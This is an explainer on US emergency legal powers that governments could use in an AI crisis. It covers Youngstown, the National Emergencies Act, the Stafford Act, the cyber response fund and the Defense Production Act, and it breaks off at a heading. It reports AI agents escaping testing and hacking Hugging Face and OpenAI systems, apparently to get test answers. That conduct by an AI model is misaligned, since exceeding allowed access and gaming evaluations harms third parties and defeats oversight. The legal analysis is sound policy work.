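# Emergency legal powers governments could use in an AI crisis

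## What an emergency power is and how to test one against an AI incident

An emergency power is a legal authority that lets officials do things they ordinarily could not, in defined circumstances and usually for a limited time. Governments have used such powers to close banks, send soldiers into cities and freeze foreign assets. Legislatures in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom wrote nearly all of their current emergency powers for wars, storms, shortages, foreign threats or market panics. When an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, officials have to apply these laws to facts their drafters did not have in mind, and sometimes the wording will not cover those facts.

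On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry, against the AI company Anthropic, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). In June, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. The most likely basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, an everyday trade law rather than an emergency statute. But an everyday law can serve as an emergency power if an agency can use it overnight,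 so such laws need the same scrutiny.

### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

Even in a crisis, an American official needs legal authority to give a company an order. Goitein (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that the US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Most of the president's emergency powers therefore come from statutes. Presidents have also claimed inherent authority under Article II of the Constitution, which creates their office. Abraham Lincoln did so when he blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the army without waiting for Congress.

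The leading case on the limits of that claim is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents were to stay on as managers for the government. They obeyed under protest, and the companies sued.

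The government's lawyers argued that Truman had inherent power to order the seizure, rather than relying on a statute. Two statutes allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, but the lawyers conceded that Truman had not met them, and they dismissed the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. On June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither.

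Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion (1952) than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential action into three categories. The president's authority is greatest when he acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress, because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges the action carries a heavy burden. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Congressional silence may in practice invite him to act there, and the result of any legal test is likely to depend more on events than on theory. The president's authority is weakest when he defies what Congress has said or clearly meant, because he then has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

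Jackson then applied the categories to the steel seizure. It did not fit the first, since the government admitted that no statute authorized it. It did not fit the second, the "zone of twilight," because Congress had already legislated on the subject. Congress had provided for seizing a plant that fails to fill compulsory government orders, for taking property through condemnation, and for other procedures under its labor laws when a strike threatened the wider economy. In 1947 it had also voted down an amendment that would have allowed seizures in emergency labor disputes. The seizure therefore fell into the third category, and Jackson concluded that it was unlawful. Justice Tom Clark also voted against Truman. The government argued that its mediation had already delayed the strike by 99 days, longer than the 80-day pause available under the labor statute, but Clark answered that the statutes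 still did not authorize the seizure.

If an order to an AI company rests on a statute, the dispute will be about whether the statute covers it. If no statute addresses the point, the president's lawyers will argue that the case falls in the zone of twilight, and the company's lawyers will try to move it into the third category by finding a procedure the president skipped or a bill Congress rejected. An agency acting alone has even less room, since it has no constitutional powers of its own to fall back on.

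Youngstown does not settle how much power a president has in an emergency. Clark believed that the president has extensive authority in a grave national emergency when Congress has set no procedure for it, and the three dissenters thought the Korean War was a grave enough emergency to justify the seizure. Rozenshtein (2025), in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, treats the case as an exception to a long pattern of judicial deference, from Lincoln's blockade to the travel bans of the first Trump administration. Goitein emphasizes the rule that Congress may constrain any presidential power as long as it stays within its own powers. The two views are compatible because, although courts have often deferred to presidents in emergencies, a president who ignores a procedure Congress wrote for that situation is still in the weakest position Jackson described.

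Truman had declared a national emergency in December 1950 and cited it in the first line of the seizure order, but the declaration gave him no power to seize the mills.

### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

In US law, a national emergency is now one that the president declares under the *National Emergencies Act* (1976). Congress passed the Act after a Senate committee found that four emergencies were in effect at once: the banking crisis of 1933, the Korean War, a postal strike in 1970 and a balance-of-payments problem in 1971. None had an end date, and each had activated all the standby powers. The committee counted 470 provisions of emergency law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021).

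The president first proclaims the emergency, immediately sends the proclamation to Congress, and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Nobody has to approve it, and the Act does not define an emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes the usual features: a sudden event of unknown duration, a danger to life or well-being, someone with the authority to recognize it as an emergency, and a need for immediate action. A serious AI incident could have all of these features, but they are not a legal test.

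Under section 301 of the Act, neither the president nor any other officer may use an emergency power until the president names the provision of law that contains it, in the declaration or in a later executive order. Goitein counts 137 such provisions, covering subjects from military deployment to communications to agriculture. If none of them covers the action the president wants to take, declaring an emergency does not help. Her example is the Washington, DC police force, which President Trump took control of in 2025 under a law with a 30-day limit. He said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not extend the limit, but none of the 137 provisions gives him authority over that force.

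During the emergency, the president and the agencies must keep an index of the orders and rules they issue under it, and the president must report to Congress on the spending in each six-month period. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of continuation in the 90 days before, and Congress does not have to vote on the renewal. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows that it is still in force and that the latest notice is dated November 2025.

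Congress can end an emergency early, but this is hard if the president objects. The Act originally let the two chambers do it with a concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. After a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that method unusable, Congress replaced it in 1985 with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that the chambers treat this as permission to vote if a member introduces a resolution. In February 2026 the House voted to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canadian goods, and the Senate had earlier passed a similar measure by 51 to 48. CFR's *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) still predicted a veto. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds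 of each chamber, so a president with the support of just over a third of one chamber can keep an emergency going indefinitely.

Many emergency powers fall outside this system because they have their own triggers. A trigger is the set of facts or the formal finding that the law requires before anyone can use the power. The president can send troops to put down unrest under the Insurrection Act without declaring a national emergency. The Defense Production Act is also permanently available. A Brennan Center guide (2019) lists separate frameworks for major disasters and public health emergencies. In an AI incident, a power with its own trigger may be quicker to use, but the trigger may also be narrower, and an official cannot get around a narrow trigger by declaring a national emergency.

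### Five questions for any power

Emergency powers also differ in what they let governments do. Some make funds, equipment and specialists available. Others require companies to supply, stop or hand over something. Still others let officials demand information, which may be what they need most in the first hours after an AI system misbehaves, when the developer (the company that trains the model) probably knows far more than the government does.

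A single statute can contain all three. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes one title of the Defense Production Act that lets the government put its contracts ahead of other orders, another that pays for subsidies, and a third that includes broad authority to collect information. People who disagree about whether the Act "applies to AI" may therefore be talking about different titles.

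Some government measures on AI do not compel anyone. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which federal officials may examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary for developers, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*. A president needs little legal authority to make such a request. If a developer refused in a crisis, officials would have to look for statutory authority to compel it.

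Five questions bring out most of what matters about a given power, in Brussels and London as much as in Washington:

1. What triggers it? If a law covers only foreign threats, an accident at an American company may fall outside it, however bad the damage.
2. Who decides that the trigger is met? It may be a president, a minister, a regulator or the European Commission, and some of them can decide much faster than others.
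3. Which agency then acts? In the steel case the president decided and the Commerce Department took the mills. An agency with the right power may have nobody who understands AI models.
4. What can the government order, and from whom? A power to make a company produce something is not obviously a power to make it stop.
5. How does the power end, and who can review its use? Rozenshtein imagines an AI attack that passes in 48 hours and leaves behind a surveillance system that nobody dismantles.

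### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

The fourth question depends heavily on where the model is. An AI model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet, so the provider can switch it off quickly. On June 12, 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending a short greeting about once a minute to Claude Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models. It got a normal reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and an error message at 6:59. An official who wants to stop a hosted model has to deal with only one company, which can comply within minutes.

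The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone may have downloaded them, and no one can recall the copies. Running such a model doesn't always take a data center. Willison (2026) wrote in November about using Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a laptop. A government can still order websites to remove the files, or order cloud companies to stop running them for particular customers, but an order to the developer doesn't stop existing copies from working. The same can happen with a hosted model if someone steals its weights, because the thief no longer needs the provider to run it.

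### Four test incidents

The four hypothetical incidents below are used to test each power because "an AI crisis" is too vague to compare with the wording of a statute. Two of them involve agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) or other systems that act without waiting for a person.

1. A US developer learns that its hosted model gives attackers dangerous help, such as working methods for breaking into the networks of power companies. Nobody has yet used that help to do harm.
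2. A US developer's agents escape from the closed environment in which the developer is testing them and break into other companies' systems. No person told them to do it.
3. Criminals download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on computers they control and use it to disable the systems of several hospitals. The developer cannot switch their copies off.
4. Many AI systems, from different companies, respond to the same event in the same way, and a financial market or a regional electricity grid fails. No single system has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked anything.

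The second incident has already happened in a milder form. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

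Legal writing has tended to start from a different scenario. In his 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein described a foreign adversary using AI against the power grid, the financial system or water treatment. He expected the president to respond within hours by invoking the Defense Production Act, inherent Article II authority and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law for foreign threats. The legal case for using such powers is much easier to make when a hostile government is involved. The first, second and fourth incidents involve no hostile government, and in the third the only foreign party that officials can readily identify is a company that published a file.

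## Whether an AI incident is an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act

When a hurricane or earthquake overwhelms a state, federal help usually comes under the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act, a 1974 law that Congress amended and renamed in 1988. The Stafford Act sets its own conditions for use, so the president can use it without declaring a national emergency. He can declare either an "emergency" or a "major disaster". An AI incident could be an emergency if it endangers people or property, but it would probably be a major disaster only if it caused a fire, flood or explosion.

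### The two definitions

Section 5122 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code defines both "emergency" and "major disaster". An emergency is any occasion when the President determines that state and local governments need federal assistance to supplement their own "efforts and capabilities". The assistance must be needed either "to save lives and to protect property and public health and safety" or to reduce or prevent "the threat of a catastrophe" anywhere in the country.

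The Stafford Act defines a major disaster as "any natural catastrophe", such as a hurricane or drought, "or, regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". The president must also determine that the event "causes damage of sufficient severity and magnitude to warrant major disaster assistance" to supplement what states, local governments and relief organizations can provide.

The president can declare an emergency, whatever its cause, if he judges that a state needs federal help. He can do so before any harm occurs, as presidents do when a hurricane is approaching. A major disaster declaration depends on the kind of event and on the damage it has already caused.

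The difference dates from 1988. Until then, both definitions contained a list of events ending in "other catastrophe". President Carter used that wording to declare emergencies over chemical waste at Love Canal in 1978 and the arrival of Cuban refugees in the Mariel boatlift of 1980 (Congressional Research Service, *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, 2026). A Senate committee objected that officials had stretched the phrase to cover man-made events, and wrote that the law was not meant for "the occasionally catastrophic consequences of social, economic, or political activity" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism*, 2023). Congress cut "other catastrophe" from the definition of a major disaster. It cut the whole list from the definition of an emergency, which made that definition broader.

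### From a governor's request to federal money

The process normally begins with a governor or the leader of a tribal nation. To request an emergency declaration under 42 U.S.C. § 5191, a governor must find that an effective response is beyond the state's capabilities, put the state's emergency plan into effect, and tell the president what the state has done and what federal aid it needs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, then makes a recommendation, but the president alone decides and can refuse the request. For a major disaster, FEMA compares the damage to public infrastructure with the state's population, among other factors. It has no such formula for emergencies.

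The president can also declare an emergency without a request if the federal government has "exclusive or preeminent responsibility and authority" over the matter. Presidents did this after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the attack on the Pentagon in 2001 and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. In 2020 President Trump issued the first such declaration for the whole country, over COVID-19. But a major disaster declaration always needs a request, according to FEMA's training page *Stafford Act*.

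This exception would fit an AI system that was attacking federal agencies or military networks. It would fit attacks on hospitals, utilities and software companies less well. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar disagreement about terrorism, where some people think the exception should not apply to an attack on a business and others regard every terrorist attack as a federal responsibility.

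An emergency declaration lets the president send federal staff, equipment and technical advisers to support state and local efforts. Federal agencies can issue warnings, help with evacuations and distribute medicine and food, and FEMA can give grants to individuals and families. Congress added crisis counseling in December 2022. An emergency declaration doesn't pay to repair or replace public infrastructure, but a major disaster declaration can. A major disaster declaration can also provide unemployment aid, money to reduce future risks and government loans for businesses. The loans would matter in an AI incident because FEMA itself gives no aid to private companies.

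Under an emergency declaration, the federal government pays at least 75 percent of eligible costs, up to $5 million for a single emergency. The U.S. Code lets the president exceed that limit if he determines that people need more help immediately, that lives, property, public health or safety face a continuing and immediate risk, and that the help will not otherwise arrive in time. He must then report to Congress. In practice, spending can far exceed the limit. New Jersey received only an emergency declaration after the September 11 attacks, but FEMA spent about $89 million there.

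A Stafford Act declaration does not let the president give orders to an AI company, such as to switch off a model, hand over its weights or keep a service running. He can coordinate relief that private organizations provide, and he can direct federal agencies to use the authority they already have. But the declaration would not give the Commerce Department, for example, any new power to compel a developer. The Act's link to compulsory powers is indirect, through the Defense Production Act, which counts some Stafford Act emergency preparedness as "national defense".

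FEMA can also work without a declaration. The president or the secretary of homeland security may assign it to coordinate the response for the agency in charge, which normally reimburses FEMA. FEMA deployed this way eleven times in 2022 and 2023. The drawback is that the fund for declared disasters is not available for these incidents.

The Stafford Act's definitions of emergency and major disaster were still current law in June 2026, when the Congressional Research Service reprinted them, but FEMA has had a turbulent two years. It began the 2025 hurricane season with only 12 percent of its incident management workforce available. A House committee passed a FEMA reform bill that year, but the bill had not had a floor vote by July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). In May 2026, a council that Trump had appointed to review FEMA recommended large changes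 to its aid programs. Cameron Hamilton arrived in August as the first permanent administrator of Trump's second term (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). In November he told a House panel that he hoped for significant changes, but he gave no details (News From The States, 2026, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*). States meanwhile don't know what support they can count on (Brown, 2026, *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*). A governor making an unusual request about software would face the same uncertainty as one asking for help after a storm, and would have fewer precedents to cite.

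### Flint, COVID-19 and other precedents

The contamination of the water supply in Flint, Michigan, is the closest precedent for a harmful event with no fire, flood or explosion. In January 2016 Governor Rick Snyder asked for a major disaster declaration. FEMA refused because the contamination was not a natural disaster and did not result from a fire, flood or explosion. Snyder appealed, arguing that the event resembled a flood because what was in the water had "flooded and damaged the city's infrastructure", and that lead getting into water is a natural process. The appeal failed, although President Obama did declare an emergency that year. A request for a major disaster declaration that described a surge of malicious network traffic as a "flood" would probably fail too.

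COVID-19 led to both emergency and major disaster declarations. Trump declared major disasters in all 50 states, the first time a president had done so for an infectious disease, even though the definition of a major disaster does not list disease. Together, Flint and COVID-19 suggest that officials treat the natural events in the definition as examples and the man-made ones as a complete list. The Congressional Research Service describes this as one of three possible readings. Under the other two, both lists are complete or both are only examples. An AI failure is man-made, so Flint is the better guide to how officials would treat it.

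Meeting a definition doesn't guarantee a declaration. In 2023 a train carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and some of its cars caught fire, but President Biden denied the state's request for a major disaster declaration. President Clinton had done the same after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996. In March 1989, four months after Congress broadened the definition of an emergency, President George H.W. Bush refused to declare one for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The mayor of Valdez told a House subcommittee that Bush refused because the spill was man-made, although the new definition did not exclude man-made events.

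Florida's request after the 2016 Pulse nightclub shooting in Orlando failed for a different reason. The governor asked for an emergency declaration and $5 million. FEMA replied that he had not shown that the response was beyond the state's capability, and had not identified any direct federal help needed to save lives or protect property. This may be the most useful precedent for an AI incident, because a state would have to specify what it wanted FEMA to do about a software problem.

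According to the Congressional Research Service, an explosion that kills 50 people could be a major disaster if it did enough damage, but a cyberattack that did equal harm without a fire or an explosion arguably could not. The best-known American case did not test whether a cyberattack could qualify. In May 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, led Colonial Pipeline to halt the flow of fuel to the East Coast. A briefing by FEMA (2021) recorded no requests for its assistance. The Energy Department led the response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021). The Transportation Department issued an "emergency declaration", but this was a separate measure that suspended limits on truck drivers' hours, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2021) show. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine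 suggested using the existing disaster system for major cyberattacks instead of setting up a special fund. Congress did create a fund, in a 2021 law that lets the secretary of homeland security open it by declaring a significant incident.

### Software harm without physical damage

There is a good textual argument that harm to software can be an emergency on its own. The definition names no cause or type of damage, and Congress deliberately removed the list that might have implied one. In the 1980s, Lowell Dodge of the General Accounting Office told a Senate hearing that he understood a proposed definition to cover "social, economic, or other manmade phenomena". He was testifying about a bill, so his view is not binding, but the wording Congress adopted in 1988 is at least as broad. FEMA has also planned for software failures. Ahead of the year 2000, when officials feared that computers would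 misread the date, it wrote a supplement to the federal response plan and prepared for many systems in different places to fail at once.

The objection is that the definition of an emergency limits the purposes of federal help, even though it doesn't limit the causes of the emergency. The help has to save lives, protect property and public health and safety, or reduce the threat of a catastrophe. Stolen source code or a week without a popular online service doesn't obviously require help for any of these purposes. A company could argue that its scrambled records are damaged property, since section 5122 does not define "property". But the company can't receive FEMA aid, and the state's governor would still have to identify help that the state needed.

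The objection is right about what must be at stake, but the Stafford Act doesn't require physical damage to come first. If a hospital's systems are down and patients are at risk, the president can act before anyone dies. A determined president might read the Act to cover a purely digital loss, but most of the help that follows a declaration would be useless.

### The four test incidents

The hospital attack is the easiest of the four to call an emergency because patients' lives are at risk. A governor could ask for medical staff, equipment and help moving patients, and FEMA could assign those tasks to the Department of Health and Human Services. If officials treated the attack as a significant cyber incident, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would lead the technical help to the victims, according to FEMA's *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2024). The definition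 of an emergency doesn't depend on whether the model is Chinese or its weights are public. A major disaster declaration is unlikely unless the attack also causes a fire or an explosion, and neither declaration would stop the criminals from running their copies of the model.

A hosted model that gives attackers working methods for breaking into power companies would not qualify as a major disaster if it had not yet caused any damage. It could qualify as an emergency, because federal help may "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". States could then receive warnings and technical advice. But the obvious remedy is for the developer to restrict the model, and a governor might struggle to show that the state also needed federal disaster aid.

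An incident in which AI agents escape from testing and break into other companies' systems is a poor fit for the Stafford Act if the agents only read files and copy code. The victims are private businesses, and no one's safety is in danger. That would change if the agents got into a water utility or an emergency call center.

If many AI systems react in the same way and cause a grid failure, the AI failure has to be considered separately from its physical effects. The blackout itself could be an emergency, since people depend on electricity for medical equipment, water and heating. If the blackout starts fires, the role of AI is irrelevant because the Act covers fires "regardless of cause", and severe enough fire damage could support a major disaster declaration. That declaration would be for the fires and would not obviously pay to repair the control software that failed. A blackout that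 killed as many people through heat might not qualify as a major disaster. President Carter refused Missouri a major disaster declaration during the 1980 heat wave and drought, which killed more than a thousand people nationwide, and presidents have not historically issued declarations for extreme heat.

The same kind of failure in a financial market may cause far larger losses than a blackout, but the case for declaring an emergency is weaker. Although investors' savings are arguably property, emergency aid under the Act, such as evacuations, medicine and advice to local governments, would not restore a market, so a governor would have little to request.

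## Declaring a significant cyber incident and opening the response fund

The secretary of homeland security can declare a "significant incident" to open a response fund, which can aid private companies that get no help from FEMA. Congress created the fund in November 2021 in the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, part of a large infrastructure law. A break-in by an AI system can qualify as easily as one by a person. But the Act doesn't let anyone give orders to a developer.

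### What the secretary has to find

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a significant incident is an incident, or a group of related incidents, that causes or is likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The harm can have any cause, not only a foreign attack. The definition excludes incidents on national security systems and on certain military and intelligence systems.

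The Act takes its definition of "incident" from a federal information security law, section 3552 of Title 44. An incident is an occurrence that jeopardizes information or an information system "without lawful authority", or is about to. Violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies also count. Almost any break-in meets this definition, but an AI failure without a break-in may not.

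Before making a declaration, the secretary must determine that a specific significant incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that resources outside the fund are probably not enough to deal with it. The secretary can still decide not to make a declaration when both conditions are met.

The secretary has to make the decision personally after consulting the National Cyber Director, a White House official who cannot veto it. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reported on November 19 that the director was leaving after clashing with other officials over AI security. The Act makes no exception for a vacancy, so a secretary who needed to act quickly would presumably consult whoever was filling in.

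The secretary must notify Congress immediately and publish the declaration within 72 hours, without naming any affected person or company. A declaration lasts up to 120 days. The secretary can renew it as often as necessary, and Congress doesn't vote on it.

### What the fund pays for, and how much is in it

Once the secretary declares a significant cyber incident, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the federal "asset response". This means helping victims protect and restore their systems, as opposed to finding the attacker. The fund can pay for work such as malware analysis and searching networks for intruders, and can make grants for replacement hardware and software or for contract staff. Federal, state, local and tribal bodies and private companies can all receive help. The secretary may sign standby contracts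 with private incident responders before any declaration.

Accepting any of this help is voluntary. In its report *Cyber Response and Recovery Act* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs agreed with the Congressional Budget Office that the bill contained no mandates on the private sector.

Congress provided $20 million a year for 2022 to 2026, of which $50,000 a year goes to the department's inspector general, leaving $99.75 million over the five years. That is about 4 percent of CISA's operations and support account for 2026, which was $2.38 billion according to AFCEA, an association for defense communications specialists. The money is available until September 30, 2028, and the power to declare a significant incident expires on November 15 of that year.

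No secretary appears to have used the power. Budget records from September 30, 2025, in OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) show that the entire 2022 and 2024 deposits carried over into the next fiscal year, and a record from the White House budget office, OMB (2025), shows the same for the 2023 deposit. A secretary could have declared an incident without spending anything, but there would have been little point. There is no public report of a declaration since the date of those records.

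### The separate system under Presidential Policy Directive 41

Federal agencies can also treat an event as a "significant cyber incident" without opening the fund. The term comes from Presidential Policy Directive 41, the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), which President Obama issued that July. Its harm test is almost identical to the one Congress later wrote into the Act, but its purpose is to assign agencies their roles. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the investigation. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, a job CISA now does. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence support.

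For a significant incident, the agencies form a joint group. They did this in December 2020, according to Defense Daily's *FBI, CISA, ODNI Coordinating Whole-Of-Government Response To Cyber Hack*, after a hack of government and private networks, reportedly by a Russian intelligence service. The directive provides no money and gives the agencies no power over companies. It is a president's instruction to his own agencies, and a later president can withdraw it without Congress's approval.

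The directive probably still stands, though its future is uncertain. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the Trump administration planned to review and possibly revise it alongside a new cyber strategy. The strategy came out in March 2026 but left specific directives to a later implementation plan, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). No repeal or replacement has become public since, but some presidential directives on cyber operations are classified, so it could have been repealed or replaced without an announcement.

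### Would the Hugging Face break-in have qualified?

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find the answers to a test they were taking. The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected the intruder, contained it and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose it was. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

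OpenAI made the connection on July 20, while investigating an alert about its own network, and announced it the next day. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used four accounts on four other online services. The company's own customers were not affected.

This was clearly an "incident", because the models had no authority to enter Hugging Face's systems. Those systems were private, so the exclusions for military and intelligence networks did not apply. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That would not have prevented a declaration, because the Act does not require intent. The notice to Congress must identify the perpetrator only "if known".

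Demonstrable harm to the country, rather than to one company, is harder to show. The case was strongest on July 16, when an unknown attacker had just held credentials for a platform that distributes AI models to the public. If the attacker had altered those models, the damage could have spread to everyone who downloaded them. By July 21 the attacker was known and the break-in was over. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the breach led federal officials and lawmakers to call for stronger AI security, which a secretary could still have cited as evidence of harm to public confidence. But the secretary has to identify harm from this breach, and much of that concern was about future attacks.

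On the public facts, a declaration would have been hard to justify, mainly because the secretary would have had to find that existing resources were insufficient. Hugging Face contained the break-in with its own staff and brought in outside forensic specialists. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how its models had behaved. Neither company has said that it ran short of money or help.

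A declaration might still have helped. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. CISA could have offered analysts and checked on the four other services, whose owners may have had fewer specialists. OpenAI could have received federal help too, because its models had broken into its own systems as well as Hugging Face's, and the Act doesn't exclude a victim that also caused the incident.

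CISA could not have ordered OpenAI to shut the models down. OpenAI did that itself. By July 23 it had reported stopping all work involving the research models most responsible, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version.

The power to declare before an attack would not have helped much either. A monitoring tool had warned OpenAI of unusual activity on June 27, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The secretary can act on an imminent incident only if someone tells the government about it, and this part of the law does not require companies to do so (incident-reporting duties are separate).

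### AI failures without a break-in

Suppose a faulty update causes a popular chatbot to give people dangerous medical advice. The damage to public health easily meets the harm test, but nobody has entered a system without permission, and the chatbot's owner was entitled to update it. The best argument for a declaration relies on the part of the definition that covers violations of law and acceptable use policies. For example, if users get a model to help them make a weapon, they have probably broken the provider's terms of use, which is an incident on a literal reading.

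That reading seems too broad. The definition comes from a law about protecting federal information systems, and nearly all the help the fund buys is for repairing computers and networks. The literal reading would also count the weapon-maker's chat as an incident because it broke the terms of use, but might exclude the bad medical advice, which is strange because the advice could hurt far more people.

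When a hosted model has shown attackers how to get into power companies' networks, the secretary can make a declaration before any attack only if a *specific* incident is likely to occur imminently. Intelligence that a criminal group was about to attack particular utilities with the model's help would probably be enough, but knowing only that the model could help someone someday would not be.

If many companies' AI systems react to the same event in the same way and a market or a power grid fails, the economic harm is obvious, and the Act lets the secretary treat related incidents as a group. But each one must still qualify as an incident, and trading programs placing orders their owners authorized don't qualify, however much harm results. Directive 41 fits a grid failure somewhat better. Its opening mentions malfunction and human error as well as malicious activity, and its definition of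 a cyber incident covers events on a network that endanger computer-controlled infrastructure, whether or not anyone acted without authority. Agencies could use the directive to coordinate, but they would have to find the money elsewhere.

The Act best fits an attack in which criminals use a downloaded model to disable several hospitals. The break-in is unlawful, the danger to health is plain, and some hospitals may be unable to pay for recovery. FEMA could help move patients under a Stafford Act declaration while CISA's fund paid to rebuild the hospitals' systems.

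### A template for an AI incident declaration

Congress could keep much of this Act if it wanted a similar declaration for AI. The harm test is broad but still meaningful, and it covers incidents that are about to happen. One named official is responsible for the decision and has to explain it to Congress. Standby contracts would be as useful with AI specialists as they are with cybersecurity firms.

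The definition of "incident" would have to expand to cover harm from what a model tells people or from what it does with its owner's permission. The fund would need to pay for different work, such as testing a model to find out what it did and whether it will do it again. In the Hugging Face case, the developer brought in the outside researchers who studied the models, but a government may not want to depend on developers to do that. The ban on naming companies, which protects victims from embarrassment, would also be a problem, because people need to know which model to stop using if one is giving out dangerous advice.

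Another proposal would also help AI companies, but permanently. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report recommending that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The industry would then have access to federal services and tools before any crisis.

The obvious objection to copying the Act is that a small fund with no power to command anyone changes very little. CISA could already advise victims before 2021, as the Senate committee acknowledged, and it doesn't need a declaration to do so now. CISA is also weaker than the agency Congress had in mind. It had lost at least a third of its staff by March 2026. In May it had an acting director and a secondary role in the government's response to the hacking threat from new AI models, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just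 as AI learned to hack* (2026). The fund can pay for contractors, but CISA staff still have to direct them.

The objection is largely right for a large AI developer, which can pay for its own recovery. The government's main concern will be getting the company to stop or to share information. The objection is less convincing for the victims. If an attack disabled 50 hospitals, the full fund would come to about $2 million for each, which could matter a great deal to a small hospital. Government agencies may need the money too. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports warnings from former officials and security experts that old systems and contractors could let a similar accident into federal networks.

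Adding a power to issue orders would mean rethinking the Act's safeguards. The secretary can renew a declaration indefinitely, but this matters little while a declaration only offers help that people are free to refuse. Unlimited renewals without a vote in Congress would be much harder to defend if a declaration also let the secretary switch off a company's product, as a law like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act might.

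## Ordering companies to supply the government under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order companies to provide goods and services, whereas the Stafford Act and the cyber response fund let officials offer help. In an AI crisis, the Act would be most useful for getting computing capacity and defensive AI tools to the people who need them. It is a weaker basis for making a developer change a model, and probably not a lawful basis for making one shut a model down. Most of the Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it.

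### What "national defense" covers

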